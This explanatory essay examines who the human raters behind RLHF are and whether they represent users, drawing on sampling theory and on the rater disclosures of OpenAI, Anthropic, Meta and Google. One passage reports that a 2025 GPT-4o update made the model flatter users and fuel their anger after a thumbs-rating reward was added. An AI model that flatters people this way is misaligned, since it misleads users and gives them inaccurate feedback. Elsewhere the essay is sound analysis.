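# How representative are the people whose feedback shapes AI values?

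## How do people's judgements reach a model's training?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing text, after which it can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without this later training named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, senators and the calendar. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences.

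Developers call the further training post-training. Part of it uses people's judgements to teach the model which answers people regard as good. Raters compare or score the model's outputs, and respondents answer surveys about how an AI should behave. Both groups are tiny compared with the number of people who use the finished model, which raises the question of whom they represent. How much that matters depends on how developers use the judgements.

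### From a choice to a training signal

People's judgements enter training as preference pairs. A developer takes a prompt, has the model write two responses, shows both to a rater and records which one the rater prefers. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be incorrect. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, and Lambert describes an early scale with eight steps from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers still reduced those answers to which response the rater preferred before training on them, discarding the strength of the preference.

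Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the older way of using such pairs. It took its standard form in 2017, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model. The reward model is usually itself a language model with an altered last layer. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links rewards to choices:

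P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. Only the gap between them counts, and adding ten to both changes nothing. Turned round, the formula converts a choice frequency p into a reward gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If raters choose A in 60 out of 100 comparisons, the gap is ln(60/40), or +0.41. An even split gives zero, and 90 out of 100 gives +2.20. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair with many judgements, the best fit is where the predicted frequency equals the observed one. Real pairs seldom get a hundred judgements, so the reward model has to estimate frequencies from many similar pairs.

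In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. Lambert derives the exact optimum, in which training multiplies the model's odds of writing A rather than B by exp(gap/β). If the model starts out indifferent between the two and the gap is +0.41, then with β at 1 it ends up writing A 60% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose it. With β at 0.1, the odds of writing A become about 58 to 1. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the calculation shows how a modest majority among raters can turn into nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

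Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. That shift, multiplied by a constant β, serves as the reward in the same Bradley-Terry formula. A 60–40 split among the raters therefore affects training in the same way, and who the raters are matters about as much whichever method a developer picks.

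### Paid raters, users and surveys

People's values enter this process by three routes, of which paid work is the best documented. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in a privacy notice that human reviewers evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers commonly buy such judgements from data vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the buyer and vendor agree on long instructions covering many unusual cases, and the vendor then delivers comparisons of responses in weekly batches over about six weeks. Each comparison costs a dollar or more.

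Raters who follow the instructions faithfully may be passing on the developer's preferences rather than their own. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own convictions. Casper and colleagues call the choice of instructions a second layer of arbitrariness, on top of the choice of people.

Users supply feedback too, mostly without pay. Chat products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and sometimes ask the user to pick between two responses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) says the company starts from written principles and uses thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply them. OpenAI published this statement after an April 2025 update, which it began to withdraw within days, made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains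 that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Several things changed at once in that update, so the episode doesn't show how much effect the thumbs ratings had on their own. It does show that developers can use clicks directly as a reward in training. The raters are also self-selected, since users decide whether to rate each answer.

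Survey answers reach a model's training less directly. Respondents say how an AI should behave, and a company uses their answers to write or revise a document that sets out the intended behaviour. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. It reported that respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and it adopted changes based on the disagreements. The company's staff decide which disagreements call for a change and how to word it.

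### What AI feedback has taken over

In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a language model does the rater's job. It receives a prompt, two responses and a principle from a written constitution, and it picks the response that fits the principle better. Its choice produces an ordinary preference pair, which is then used as in RLHF. The same model can also criticise draft answers and rewrite them to fit the principles, and the trained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.

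Feedback of this kind has spread far beyond constitutions, largely because of price. Lambert puts an AI judgement at under one cent. His rule of thumb for the trade-off is that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but carry biases that show up across the whole dataset. (The "little bias" presumably refers to mistakes of judgement. It can't refer to who the humans are, since a lopsided pool is a systematic bias of just the sort that careful filtering leaves in place.)

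It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the training signal still comes from people. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation, synthetic data and data from Anthropic's own products among the company's sources. Lambert says that nobody has published the proportions for the latest models. In his account, models now write most of the example answers used in training. He also says that for mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward correct ones without using anyone's preferences. For preference data, academic studies get comparable results from AI and human judgements, but the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. People also write the principles, settle difficult cases that some pipelines send to them, and create the benchmarks developers use to test everything else.

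### A pool of two groups

Suppose that a rater pool, meaning all the people whose ratings are available to a given training run, consists of 80% group 1 and 20% group 2. The groups could be age brackets, countries or political camps. For some prompt, members of group 1 prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and members of group 2 prefer A only 20% of the time. If everyone rates equally often, the pooled preference for A is

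0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

and the reward gap is +0.41. Training pushes the model towards A.

If the groups are equal in number and every individual's opinion stays the same, the pooled preference for A is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. The gap is then ln(45/55), or −0.20, so the model learns to rank A lower instead of higher. The sign flips where group 1 makes up 60% of the pool. If both groups preferred A equally often, changing the mix would have no effect. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) give the general rule that who labels matters when the labellers' characteristics correlate with the labels they give.

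You can't tell from the 60% figure that two groups disagree, because a pool in which every person leaned 60–40 towards A would produce the same frequency and the same gap. The usual mathematical description of RLHF leaves out this problem because it assumes one human with one reward function. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that in practice the reward model learns from the aggregated choices of many crowdworkers, and ask whose values it then encodes.

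Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the feedback but is never given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on applying to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers (80% in one version of the example) come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but harms the students who depended on the information a great deal.

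A simple majority of choices doesn't reflect that imbalance, because a mild preference and a desperate one each count as one choice. The same authors prove that, with more than two possible answers, the learned rewards follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Training on pooled preferences is thus a kind of election in which the make-up of the pool determines how many votes each group has.

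### Population, frame, pool and sample

Whether the 80–20 pool is a bad one depends on the people it is meant to represent, whom survey researchers call the target population. If the model will serve a community that is itself 80% group 1, then +0.41 correctly reflects that community's majority. If it will serve a country with equal numbers in each group, the right figure is −0.20. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) treats choosing the target population as the first step for anyone who wants a dataset to capture a range of beliefs, and gives the example of researchers who asked only women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. For much training data, nobody has made this choice. Eckman and colleagues present the target population for labelling as an open question.

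After the target population comes the sampling frame, the list or channel from which people can be selected. *Lessons Learnt in Conducting Survey Research* (2017), which draws on surveys of software engineers, warns that suitable frames are rarely available and that a good one must not favor some parts of the population over others. A data vendor's register of workers is a frame. Let the country above have equal groups, and suppose that group 2 signs up with the vendor less often and, once registered, accepts fewer rating jobs. The example might then unfold like this:

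| | Share of group 1 | Preference for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| Sampling frame (the vendor's register) | 70% | 55% | +0.20 |
| Rater pool (those who rate) | 80% | 60% | +0.41 |

The lesson has already reversed at the register, before anyone has rated anything.

A sample is the set of people who take part. The rater pool is a sample of the country, and the few raters who see any one pair are a smaller sample from the pool. Eckman and colleagues say that large labelling projects usually use about three raters per item. Three raters drawn at random from the 80–20 pool will all belong to group 1 about half the time. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms* estimates that capturing the spread of beliefs on a single item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. It cites a study that used 641 raters, but for only 15 items.

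Collecting more ratings from the same pool reduces random error, but it doesn't make the pool more representative. With 100 independent ratings, the observed preference for A has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it has one of about half a point. But the estimate gets closer to the pool's 60%, not the country's 45%. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that this is true of labelling in general, and that even sampling uniformly from a pool of annotators and aggregating their labels gives an inaccurate model of the broader population. Taking a majority vote on each item makes the problem worse because it discards the less popular opinion, which in this example is 40% of the pool's choices.

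The pool differs from the country because some people are more likely than others to end up in it. Each person's chance of being in the sample is called their inclusion probability. To turn equal groups into an 80–20 pool, a member of group 1 must be four times as likely to be included as a member of group 2. In a probability sample, researchers draw people by chance and every member of the population has a known, non-zero inclusion probability, so the researchers would know about the factor of four and could allow for it. Crowdwork platforms and feedback buttons yield opt-in samples, in which people volunteer and nobody knows their inclusion probabilities. When someone calls a pool representative, we can therefore examine both how its members came to be in it and how closely the finished group resembles the population.

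## What makes a group of people representative?

Statisticians have disagreed since the 1890s about which of two tests of representativeness matters more. A process-based test examines who could have been selected for the sample, and with what probability. A composition-based test checks whether the finished group has the same proportions of, for example, women, city dwellers or pensioners as the population. A rater pool can pass one test and fail the other.

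### Kiær's miniature

In 1895 Anders Kiær, the first director of Norway's statistical office, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could learn about a population by studying only part of it. He promised an "approximate miniature" of the population, showing variation and extremes as well as averages. One critic replied that calculation could not replace "the real observation of facts" (quoted in Chasalow and Levy, 2021, *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*). Kiær could show that his results were accurate but had no theory to explain why (Zhao, 2020, *Sample representation in the social sciences*).

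Kiær made his miniatures in two ways. For one sample, he selected people by arbitrary features such as the first letter of their surname, so that occupation and class could not affect the choice. For another, he used the census to decide how many people each county should supply and picked districts that reflected the main industries. He then relied on his enumerators to visit rich and poor households as well as typical middle-class ones. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. nonprobability sampling*, calls Kiær's method purposive, meaning that the researcher deliberately picks a sample that resembles the population. That description fits the county sample better than the surname sample.

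Kiær also had to explain why a sample that matched the census on occupation should match the population on traits the census hadn't covered. He compared the sample and the population to a small barrel and a large one. If probes from every direction bring up the same mixture from both, he argued, then what a closer study finds in the small barrel also holds for the large one. But a sample can match the population on every trait that has been checked and still differ on others.

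By the 1920s most statisticians accepted sampling but disagreed about whether selection should be random or purposive. A 1926 report for the Institute recommended both. At about that time two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep before the authorities destroyed the rest. They kept those of 29 of the country's 214 districts, chosen so that their averages matched Italy's on seven characteristics, including the birth rate.

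Neyman (1934) reported in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that the seven averages agreed well with the national ones, but the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. The spread of values around the average agreed even less well, including for those seven characteristics. Gini and Galvani came to doubt that the phrase "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

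### Neyman's representative method

The statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed using the word "representative" for the sampling method rather than the sample. By his definition, a method is representative if researchers can use any sample they might draw to calculate a range for the value they are estimating, and can keep the share of wrong ranges below a limit set in advance, whatever the population is like. He called these ranges confidence intervals.

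Suppose researchers draw 1,000 people at random from a country and 55% of them prefer answer A. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%. If the researchers draw many such samples, about one interval in twenty will miss the country's true figure, and they won't know which ones. Neyman wrote that such errors were unavoidable but that researchers would know how often they happen.

Purposive selection offers no such limit, because its accuracy depends on how the matched characteristic is related to the one under study. Gini and Galvani's calculations required a straight-line relation. Suppose half of a population is 25 and half is 65, and a researcher recruits only 45-year-olds, so that the average age matches. If support for answer A rises or falls steadily with age, the 45-year-olds will give the right figure. But if A is preferred by 40% of 25-year-olds, 40% of 65-year-olds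 and 60% of 45-year-olds, the researcher will report 60% instead of 40%. When Neyman used the full census to plot income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the line was far from straight.

Neyman noticed that deliberate matching can also do harm. In a survey of Bulgarian farming, the investigators favoured villages whose farms resembled those of the surrounding region. Neyman objected that the variation between villages was worth knowing too, and that favouring typical villages would bias estimates of it. Similarly, a company that picked the most typical members of each group as raters would underestimate how much people within the group disagree.

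Neyman wanted researchers to use what they knew about groups. He recommended stratified random sampling, in which they divide the population into groups, called strata, and sample at random within each one. For a survey of Polish workers on which he advised, the researchers split the country into 113 strata and drew 1,621 of its 123,383 small census districts. A stratum can make up a larger or smaller share of the sample than of the population. As Chasalow and Levy point out, a representative method in Neyman's sense can therefore produce a sample that is nothing like a miniature of the population.

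### Kruskal and Mosteller's catalogue

Neyman's definition never replaced the older ones. In four articles published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected the ways in which writers used the term "representative sample". *Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online statistics course, puts their count at nine definitions, all of them common. Chasalow and Levy list five of the meanings, and a company that calls its raters representative could have any of them in mind:

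| Meaning | What the company would be claiming |
|---|---|
| General acclaim | The ratings are good (no details given) |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing about people affected their chance of becoming raters |
| Miniature | The pool has the same proportions as the population |
| Typicality | The raters are ordinary members of the population |
| Coverage | Every relevant group has members in the pool, in whatever proportion |

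The process-based test comes from the idea of representativeness as the absence of selective forces, and the composition-based test from the idea of a miniature. Machine-learning researchers often use "representative" to mean coverage. Chasalow and Levy give the example of "user-representative sets", Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji's term for datasets that represent each subgroup of users equally. If one of two groups makes up 10% of the users, researchers building such a dataset deliberately give that group half the places.

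The term "representative sampling" is still in use, although the sampling statistician Leslie Kish called it "easier to avoid because it is disappearing from the technical vocabulary" (quoted in *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)*). Chasalow and Levy advise using the word "representative" sparingly and seldom on its own, which in practice means adding what the sample represents and in what respect.

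### Checking the process

The process-based test has four conditions. It makes sense to check them in order, because a failure at one stage limits what later stages can achieve.

**A named population.** Kish wanted researchers to define a population by content, units, extent and time. "All adults, as individuals, living in Kenya in October 2026" meets that standard. "Our users" does not, because it could mean everyone with an account or only those who were active last week. (Whether the named population is the right one is a separate dispute.)

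**A representative sample needs a frame that covers the population.** EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Sampling*, a guide from a network of social scientists who run field experiments, distinguishes undercoverage, where the frame omits members of the population, from overcoverage, where it includes outsiders. Undercoverage is harder to deal with because people missing from the frame have no chance of being selected. In the earlier example, a fair lottery among the workers on the data vendor's lopsided register would support conclusions about the register but not about the country.

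A sample can be called representative if it is drawn by chance and everyone in the population has a known, non-zero probability of being included, even if those probabilities differ. EGAP describes a population of 1,000 men and 1,500 women from which researchers draw 100 of each, so a man's probability is 1 in 10 and a woman's is 1 in 15. The sample is half female and the population is 60% female, but the draw still meets this standard because the researchers can count each man as ten people and each woman as fifteen. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) trace this weighting method to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson.

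Researchers need to know each person's probability of being selected, so a haphazard choice is not enough. Survey interviewers sometimes follow a "random walk", turning right at each corner and calling at every fifth dwelling. A household's probability of selection then depends on the street layout and housing density, and the researchers don't know what it is. A company with a chat product could select users with known probabilities. If it asks for a rating after a randomly chosen 1% of conversations, a user with 50 conversations a month has about a 40% chance of receiving at least one request that month, while a user with one conversation has a 1% chance. Heavy users receive most of the requests, but the company can calculate the probabilities from its logs.

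**Answers from the people selected.** Even a properly random sample is no longer random, for practical purposes, when many of the people selected do not answer. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled more than 10 million Americans about the presidential election and received 2.4 million replies. It predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%, but Roosevelt won by 62% to 38%. Textbooks usually blame the frame, a set of subscriber, car-registration and telephone lists on which wealthier voters were overrepresented, which would mean the poll failed the coverage condition. Zhao mentions a 1976 article that instead blames the people who never replied, which would mean it failed the response condition. On either explanation, 2.4 million replies did not make up for the failure.

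### Checking the composition

A composition-based test takes a list of characteristics and compares the sample's figures for each with those of the population the researcher has in mind. When recruiting for his early opinion polls in the 1930s, George Gallup's organisation set quotas that mirrored the main divisions of the population and left interviewers to find people who filled them. According to the historian Sarah Igo, whom Chasalow and Levy cite, these polls probably had too few women, immigrants, African Americans and people on low incomes, partly because such people did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

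The simplest version of the test takes one characteristic at a time. Statisticians call the resulting proportions marginals, because they appear in the margins of a table that crosses one characteristic with another. A stricter version compares the cells inside the table, which make up the joint distribution. Suppose 60% of a country's people are urban, half are under 45, and age has nothing to do with where people live. A company recruits 100 raters who match the country on both counts:

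| | Per 100 people in the country | In the rater pool | Share preferring answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, urban | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Older, urban | 30 | 10 | 70% |
| Younger, rural | 20 | 0 | 70% |
| Older, rural | 20 | 40 | 40% |

The pool is 60% urban and half its members are under 45, so it matches the country on each trait separately, but it has no rural people under 45. Nationally, 55% of people prefer A, compared with 43% of the pool. A reward model trained on the pool's choices would learn to rank A below B, the reverse of the national majority's preference.

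Matching the marginals gives the wrong average here because age has opposite effects in towns and the countryside. If being older shifted the preference by the same number of points everywhere, any pool with the right marginals would produce the right average, even if it included nobody from some combinations of age and location. A company that checks only marginals is therefore assuming that each characteristic has the same effect regardless of the others.

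Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible, because just twenty yes-or-no characteristics form more than a million combinations, far more than any rater pool could fill. Chasalow and Levy call a match on everything the "universal representativeness ideal" and argue that nobody can reach it. The sample would have to match the population's share of people with each combination of characteristics, and a complete miniature would also have to contain a miniature of itself. They recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to assemble a congress that represents all humanity. One delegate might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans and men with red beards, and the group eventually finds that only the whole world could represent everyone.

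Someone has to choose which characteristics of the population a sample should match. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, propose a rule for medical trials, where researchers want to know whether a treatment's effect will carry over from the sample to the population. Under their rule, cause and effect must work the same way in both groups. The sample must also match the population on the other direct causes of the outcome and on outside causes of any step between treatment and outcome, but it can differ in every other respect.

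Their rule concerns the effect of a treatment, but the reasoning helps with raters too. If the region people live in affects their preferences only through the language they speak, a pool that matches on language need not match on region. To apply the rule, however, one has to know what causes the outcome. Medical researchers often have some idea. For preferences between two chatbot answers, the list of causes is much less certain. (How to put a number on the closeness of a match is a further problem.)

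### Ten people from two sources

The *Dictionary of Epidemiology*, quoted by Sikorski and colleagues, warns that probability sampling does not ensure that a sample resembles the population in every relevant respect. It adds that a sample that resembles the population on the factors checked may still differ on others.

Take a large population that is 60% urban and draw ten people at random. The probability of getting exactly six urban members is

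(10! / (6! × 4!)) × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ = 210 × 0.0467 × 0.0256 ≈ 0.25

A perfectly random lottery therefore produces a group with the wrong proportions three times out of four. Urban residents are a minority in about one draw in six. If the researcher also wants exactly five women, and half the population is female, only about 6% of draws will meet both requirements.

Larger draws come closer to the population's makeup, although exact matches become rarer. With 1,000 people, the chance of exactly 600 urban members is under 3%, but the urban share falls within three percentage points of 60% about 95% of the time. A lopsided draw is therefore a considerable concern for a panel of ten, and less of one for a larger group.

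Now suppose that six urban and four rural people volunteer through an internet forum about AI. They match the population's urban-rural split exactly, but they fail the process-based test because people who never visit the forum could not have joined, and nobody knows how likely any given visitor was to volunteer. The volunteers probably know more about chatbots than most people do, and they may be more enthusiastic or more worried about them. If 80% of both urban and rural forum members prefer a long technical answer, compared with 45% of the population, matching the urban-rural split does not correct the difference.

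Stratified sampling passes both tests, at least with respect to where people live. The researcher picks six people at random from a list of all urban residents and four from a list of all rural ones. The urban share is always right, and the sample's other characteristics are still left to chance.

### What a chance draw covers

In a lottery where everyone has the same chance of selection, people who distrust technology or like long answers will, on average over many draws, appear in the sample at the same rate as in the population. This holds even for traits that nobody has measured or thought of. Margaret Hogg, an early advocate of random sampling whom Chasalow and Levy quote, argued that only a random sample justifies drawing conclusions about characteristics that cannot be tested from those that can. Kiær's barrels left that inference unsupported, and it failed in the Italian sample.

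EGAP illustrates what "on average" means here with six people whose incomes, in thousands of dollars, are 25, 18, 33, 22, 50 and 45. Their mean income is about 32. There are fifteen ways to choose four of the six, and the average income of the four ranges from 24.5 to 38.25. The mean of those fifteen averages is also about 32. Any particular group's average may be far from the mean of all six, but the method does not tend to produce averages that are too high or too low.

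*Statistics and language* argues that the definition of a representative sample should not exclude random draws that look wrong. If five people are drawn at random from a population that is symmetrical around its average, all five will lie above the average in one draw out of 32, and most onlookers would call that sample unrepresentative. But if a representative sample had to include someone on each side, the population average would always lie between the sample's lowest and highest values. Five observations would then be enough to state a range for the average with complete certainty, which no statistician would accept. Anyone who assumes that a sample mirrors the population is claiming to already know part of what the sample was supposed to reveal.

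### Zhao's case for balance

Zhao calls the tradition that follows Neyman "design-based", because it justifies conclusions by how the sample was drawn, and argues that social scientists should adopt a "model-based" alternative. One objection Zhao raises is that researchers have a single sample, not the long run of repeated draws. The National Comorbidity Survey, a large American study of mental illness, used a probability sample that was 47.5% male when the population was 49.1% male. Its researchers adjusted the results for sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and urbanicity. Researchers on a comparable German survey adjusted for sex, age, marital status and employment, while those on an Australian one made no such adjustment. Zhao argues that these adjustments would be unnecessary if a random draw were enough to make a sample representative, and that design-based theory doesn't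 specify which characteristics to adjust for.

This objection is a good one for a handful of people, as the draws of ten showed, but it is weaker for large samples. If men and women differed by 20 percentage points on some question, a shortfall of 1.6 points in the share of men would shift the overall result by about a third of a point. Neyman's stratified draws also relied on knowledge about groups, so his approach has more room for such knowledge than Zhao allows.

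Zhao's other objection, that real samples are rarely random, is more damaging. Between 78% and 88% of the studies with American participants published in five developmental science journals from 2007 to 2011 used convenience samples, meaning whoever was easiest to recruit. A random sample of humanity as a whole is practically impossible. All these samples fail the process-based test, which gives researchers no way to tell which are worse or to decide what to improve first. Zhao suspects that this is why psychologists kept recruiting undergraduates for decades after their colleagues had identified the problem. Volunteer rater pools also fail the test, so it can't be used to compare them or to decide how to improve them.

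In the model-based approach, which the statistician Richard Royall developed from the late 1960s, researchers use the people they have observed to predict the answers of the people they haven't. On this view, a sample is representative if it is balanced, meaning that the two groups are alike in every characteristic that affects the answers. How the observed people came to take part does not matter in itself.

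The advantage is that the assumptions are stated openly. Suppose a company claims that age, country and religion account for most of the differences in how people rate answers, and shows that its pool matches the population on all three. If a critic replies that experience with chatbots matters more, the company can collect data on experience and check whether the ratings vary with it. Zhao recommends that researchers report a few characteristics they have reason to think are relevant, and defend the choice, instead of printing the usual table of age and gender.

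### What balance leaves open

People who collect data about preferences usually do so because they don't know what the preferences depend on. Zhao acknowledges this difficulty and says the model-based approach offers no easy route to a representative sample either. Royall and a colleague proved that balance protects many estimates, though not all, when researchers are wrong about the form of a relation, for instance when they mistake a curve for a straight line. If the balance is only approximate, so is the protection. In one of Zhao's examples, a researcher studying generosity recruits people from the top and bottom of the wealth scale. This works if generosity changes steadily with wealth, but fails if people in the middle don't fit that pattern, as happened with the 45-year-olds.

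A balanced sample also doesn't come with anything like Neyman's limit on the rate of error. Researchers can calculate a margin of error for the AI-forum volunteers, but it will be valid only if interest in AI doesn't affect their answers, or if someone has measured that interest and adjusted for it. The urban-rural match provides no evidence about whether interest in AI affects their answers.

Zhao also hopes that imperfect samples can support one another. If a sample balanced on wealth and another balanced on age give similar results, Zhao infers that a sample balanced on both would have given that result too. Agreement alone doesn't justify this inference, because the two samples might agree as a result of a shared bias, for example if both came from the same AI forum. The inference would be more persuasive if the samples came from different sources and were unlikely to omit the same kinds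 of people.

The process-based test's guarantee applies only when its conditions hold. Most rater pools fail those conditions, either in the sampling frame or in how raters are drawn from it, so companies can at most offer evidence about the pool's composition. The usefulness of that evidence depends on whether they recorded the characteristics that influence ratings.

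## Who rates the outputs of deployed models?

The most detailed public record of the raters behind a commercial model dates from 2022 and describes about 40 people. OpenAI hired them to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. The leading developers have since published much less about their raters, so a good deal of what outsiders know is four years old.

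### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI found its raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues say they wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. For legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic characteristics, so they tested the candidates instead.

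Candidates flagged passages that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and ranked several model responses by quality. The researchers measured how often these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings and a writing score of 6, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective.

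The closest thing to a quota was a question asking candidates for which cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted the team to be representative in the sense that its members could together recognise such speech in many areas. But the question didn't ask which groups candidates belonged to, so a confident candidate could name groups he or she had never been part of.

After hiring the raters, the researchers wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were therefore aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'. They kept the team of raters small so that they could stay in close contact with it, and wrote that the raters were clearly not representative of everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

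Outsiders know about the team's make-up only from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 people answered. Fourteen of them were under 35 and nobody was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. The nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About half the team didn't reply. If there were exactly 40 contractors, between 14 and 35 of them (35% to 88%) were under 35.

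Later writers have sometimes treated these figures as firmer than they are. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe OpenAI's annotators as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi, and say these two groups made up 50% of all its crowdworkers. In the 2022 survey, they were eight of 18 people, or 44%. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documentation, says 53% of raters were based in Southeast Asia, but that figure is for ethnicity. It is also doubtful, because the published table has no South Asian category and some of the Bangladeshis probably chose Southeast Asian as the nearest option.

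### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic described a looser procedure the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers needed a "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record on the site. The researchers had tried MTurk's general and international workforce and thought the data was considerably worse, though they based this on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

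They then read the model's conversations with the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept the workers whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated, conjecturing that people who write well also judge answers well. They recruited more people on Upwork in a similar way.

Anthropic did not screen raters for agreement with its researchers. When the researchers checked afterwards, the raters agreed with them about 63% of the time on average, below OpenAI's 75% cutoff. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different tasks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets Anthropic's approach as choosing raters for their skill in thinking about complex questions.

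Anthropic published demographic figures for 115 general workers and for 28 "select" workers, its name for those it chose to keep working with:

| | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 or over | 39% | 11% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

There were only 28 select workers, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The age difference is less likely to be. If Anthropic had drawn 28 people at random from a group with the general workers' ages, three or fewer would have been 45 or over in only about one in a thousand draws. Something in the process favoured younger people, although nobody had asked for them. It could have been the researchers' taste in conversation, the recruitment on Upwork or older workers' willingness to stay.

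### Disclosure since 2023

Chalkidis went through the public documentation of six families of models, from InstructGPT to GPT-5 and from Anthropic's 2022 work to Claude 4, and looked for ten kinds of information, including how each developer hired, screened and trained its raters. The answers for raters come to this:

| Developer and models | Number and location of raters | Selection | Demographics |
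|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | About 40, mostly in the US and Southeast Asia | Four-part test | 19 respondents |
| Anthropic, research models (2022) | US; about 20 people gave 80% of the data | MTurk qualification, quality of dialogue | 115 general and 28 select workers |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Not disclosed | Tests of language, guidelines and sensitive topics | Not disclosed |
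| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and Claude 4 | Not disclosed | Through "several data work platforms" | Not disclosed |
| Google, Gemini | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Diversity considered in "certain" projects |
| Meta, Llama 3 and 4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed (Llama 4 used vendors) | Not disclosed |
| Google, Gemma; Alibaba, Qwen | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

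Some of the filled cells in the table are less informative than they appear. Meta described its tests when discussing people who wrote example answers, and Chalkidis could not establish whether the people who compared responses also took them. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not publish how many people made them. Google's remark about diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity may not apply to preference data.

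Chalkidis found no information on the number of raters, their countries, languages or qualifications, or how they were screened for the 2025 releases in the survey, which include GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in their documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 whether or how they used human-collected data in training. The survey was last revised in September 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

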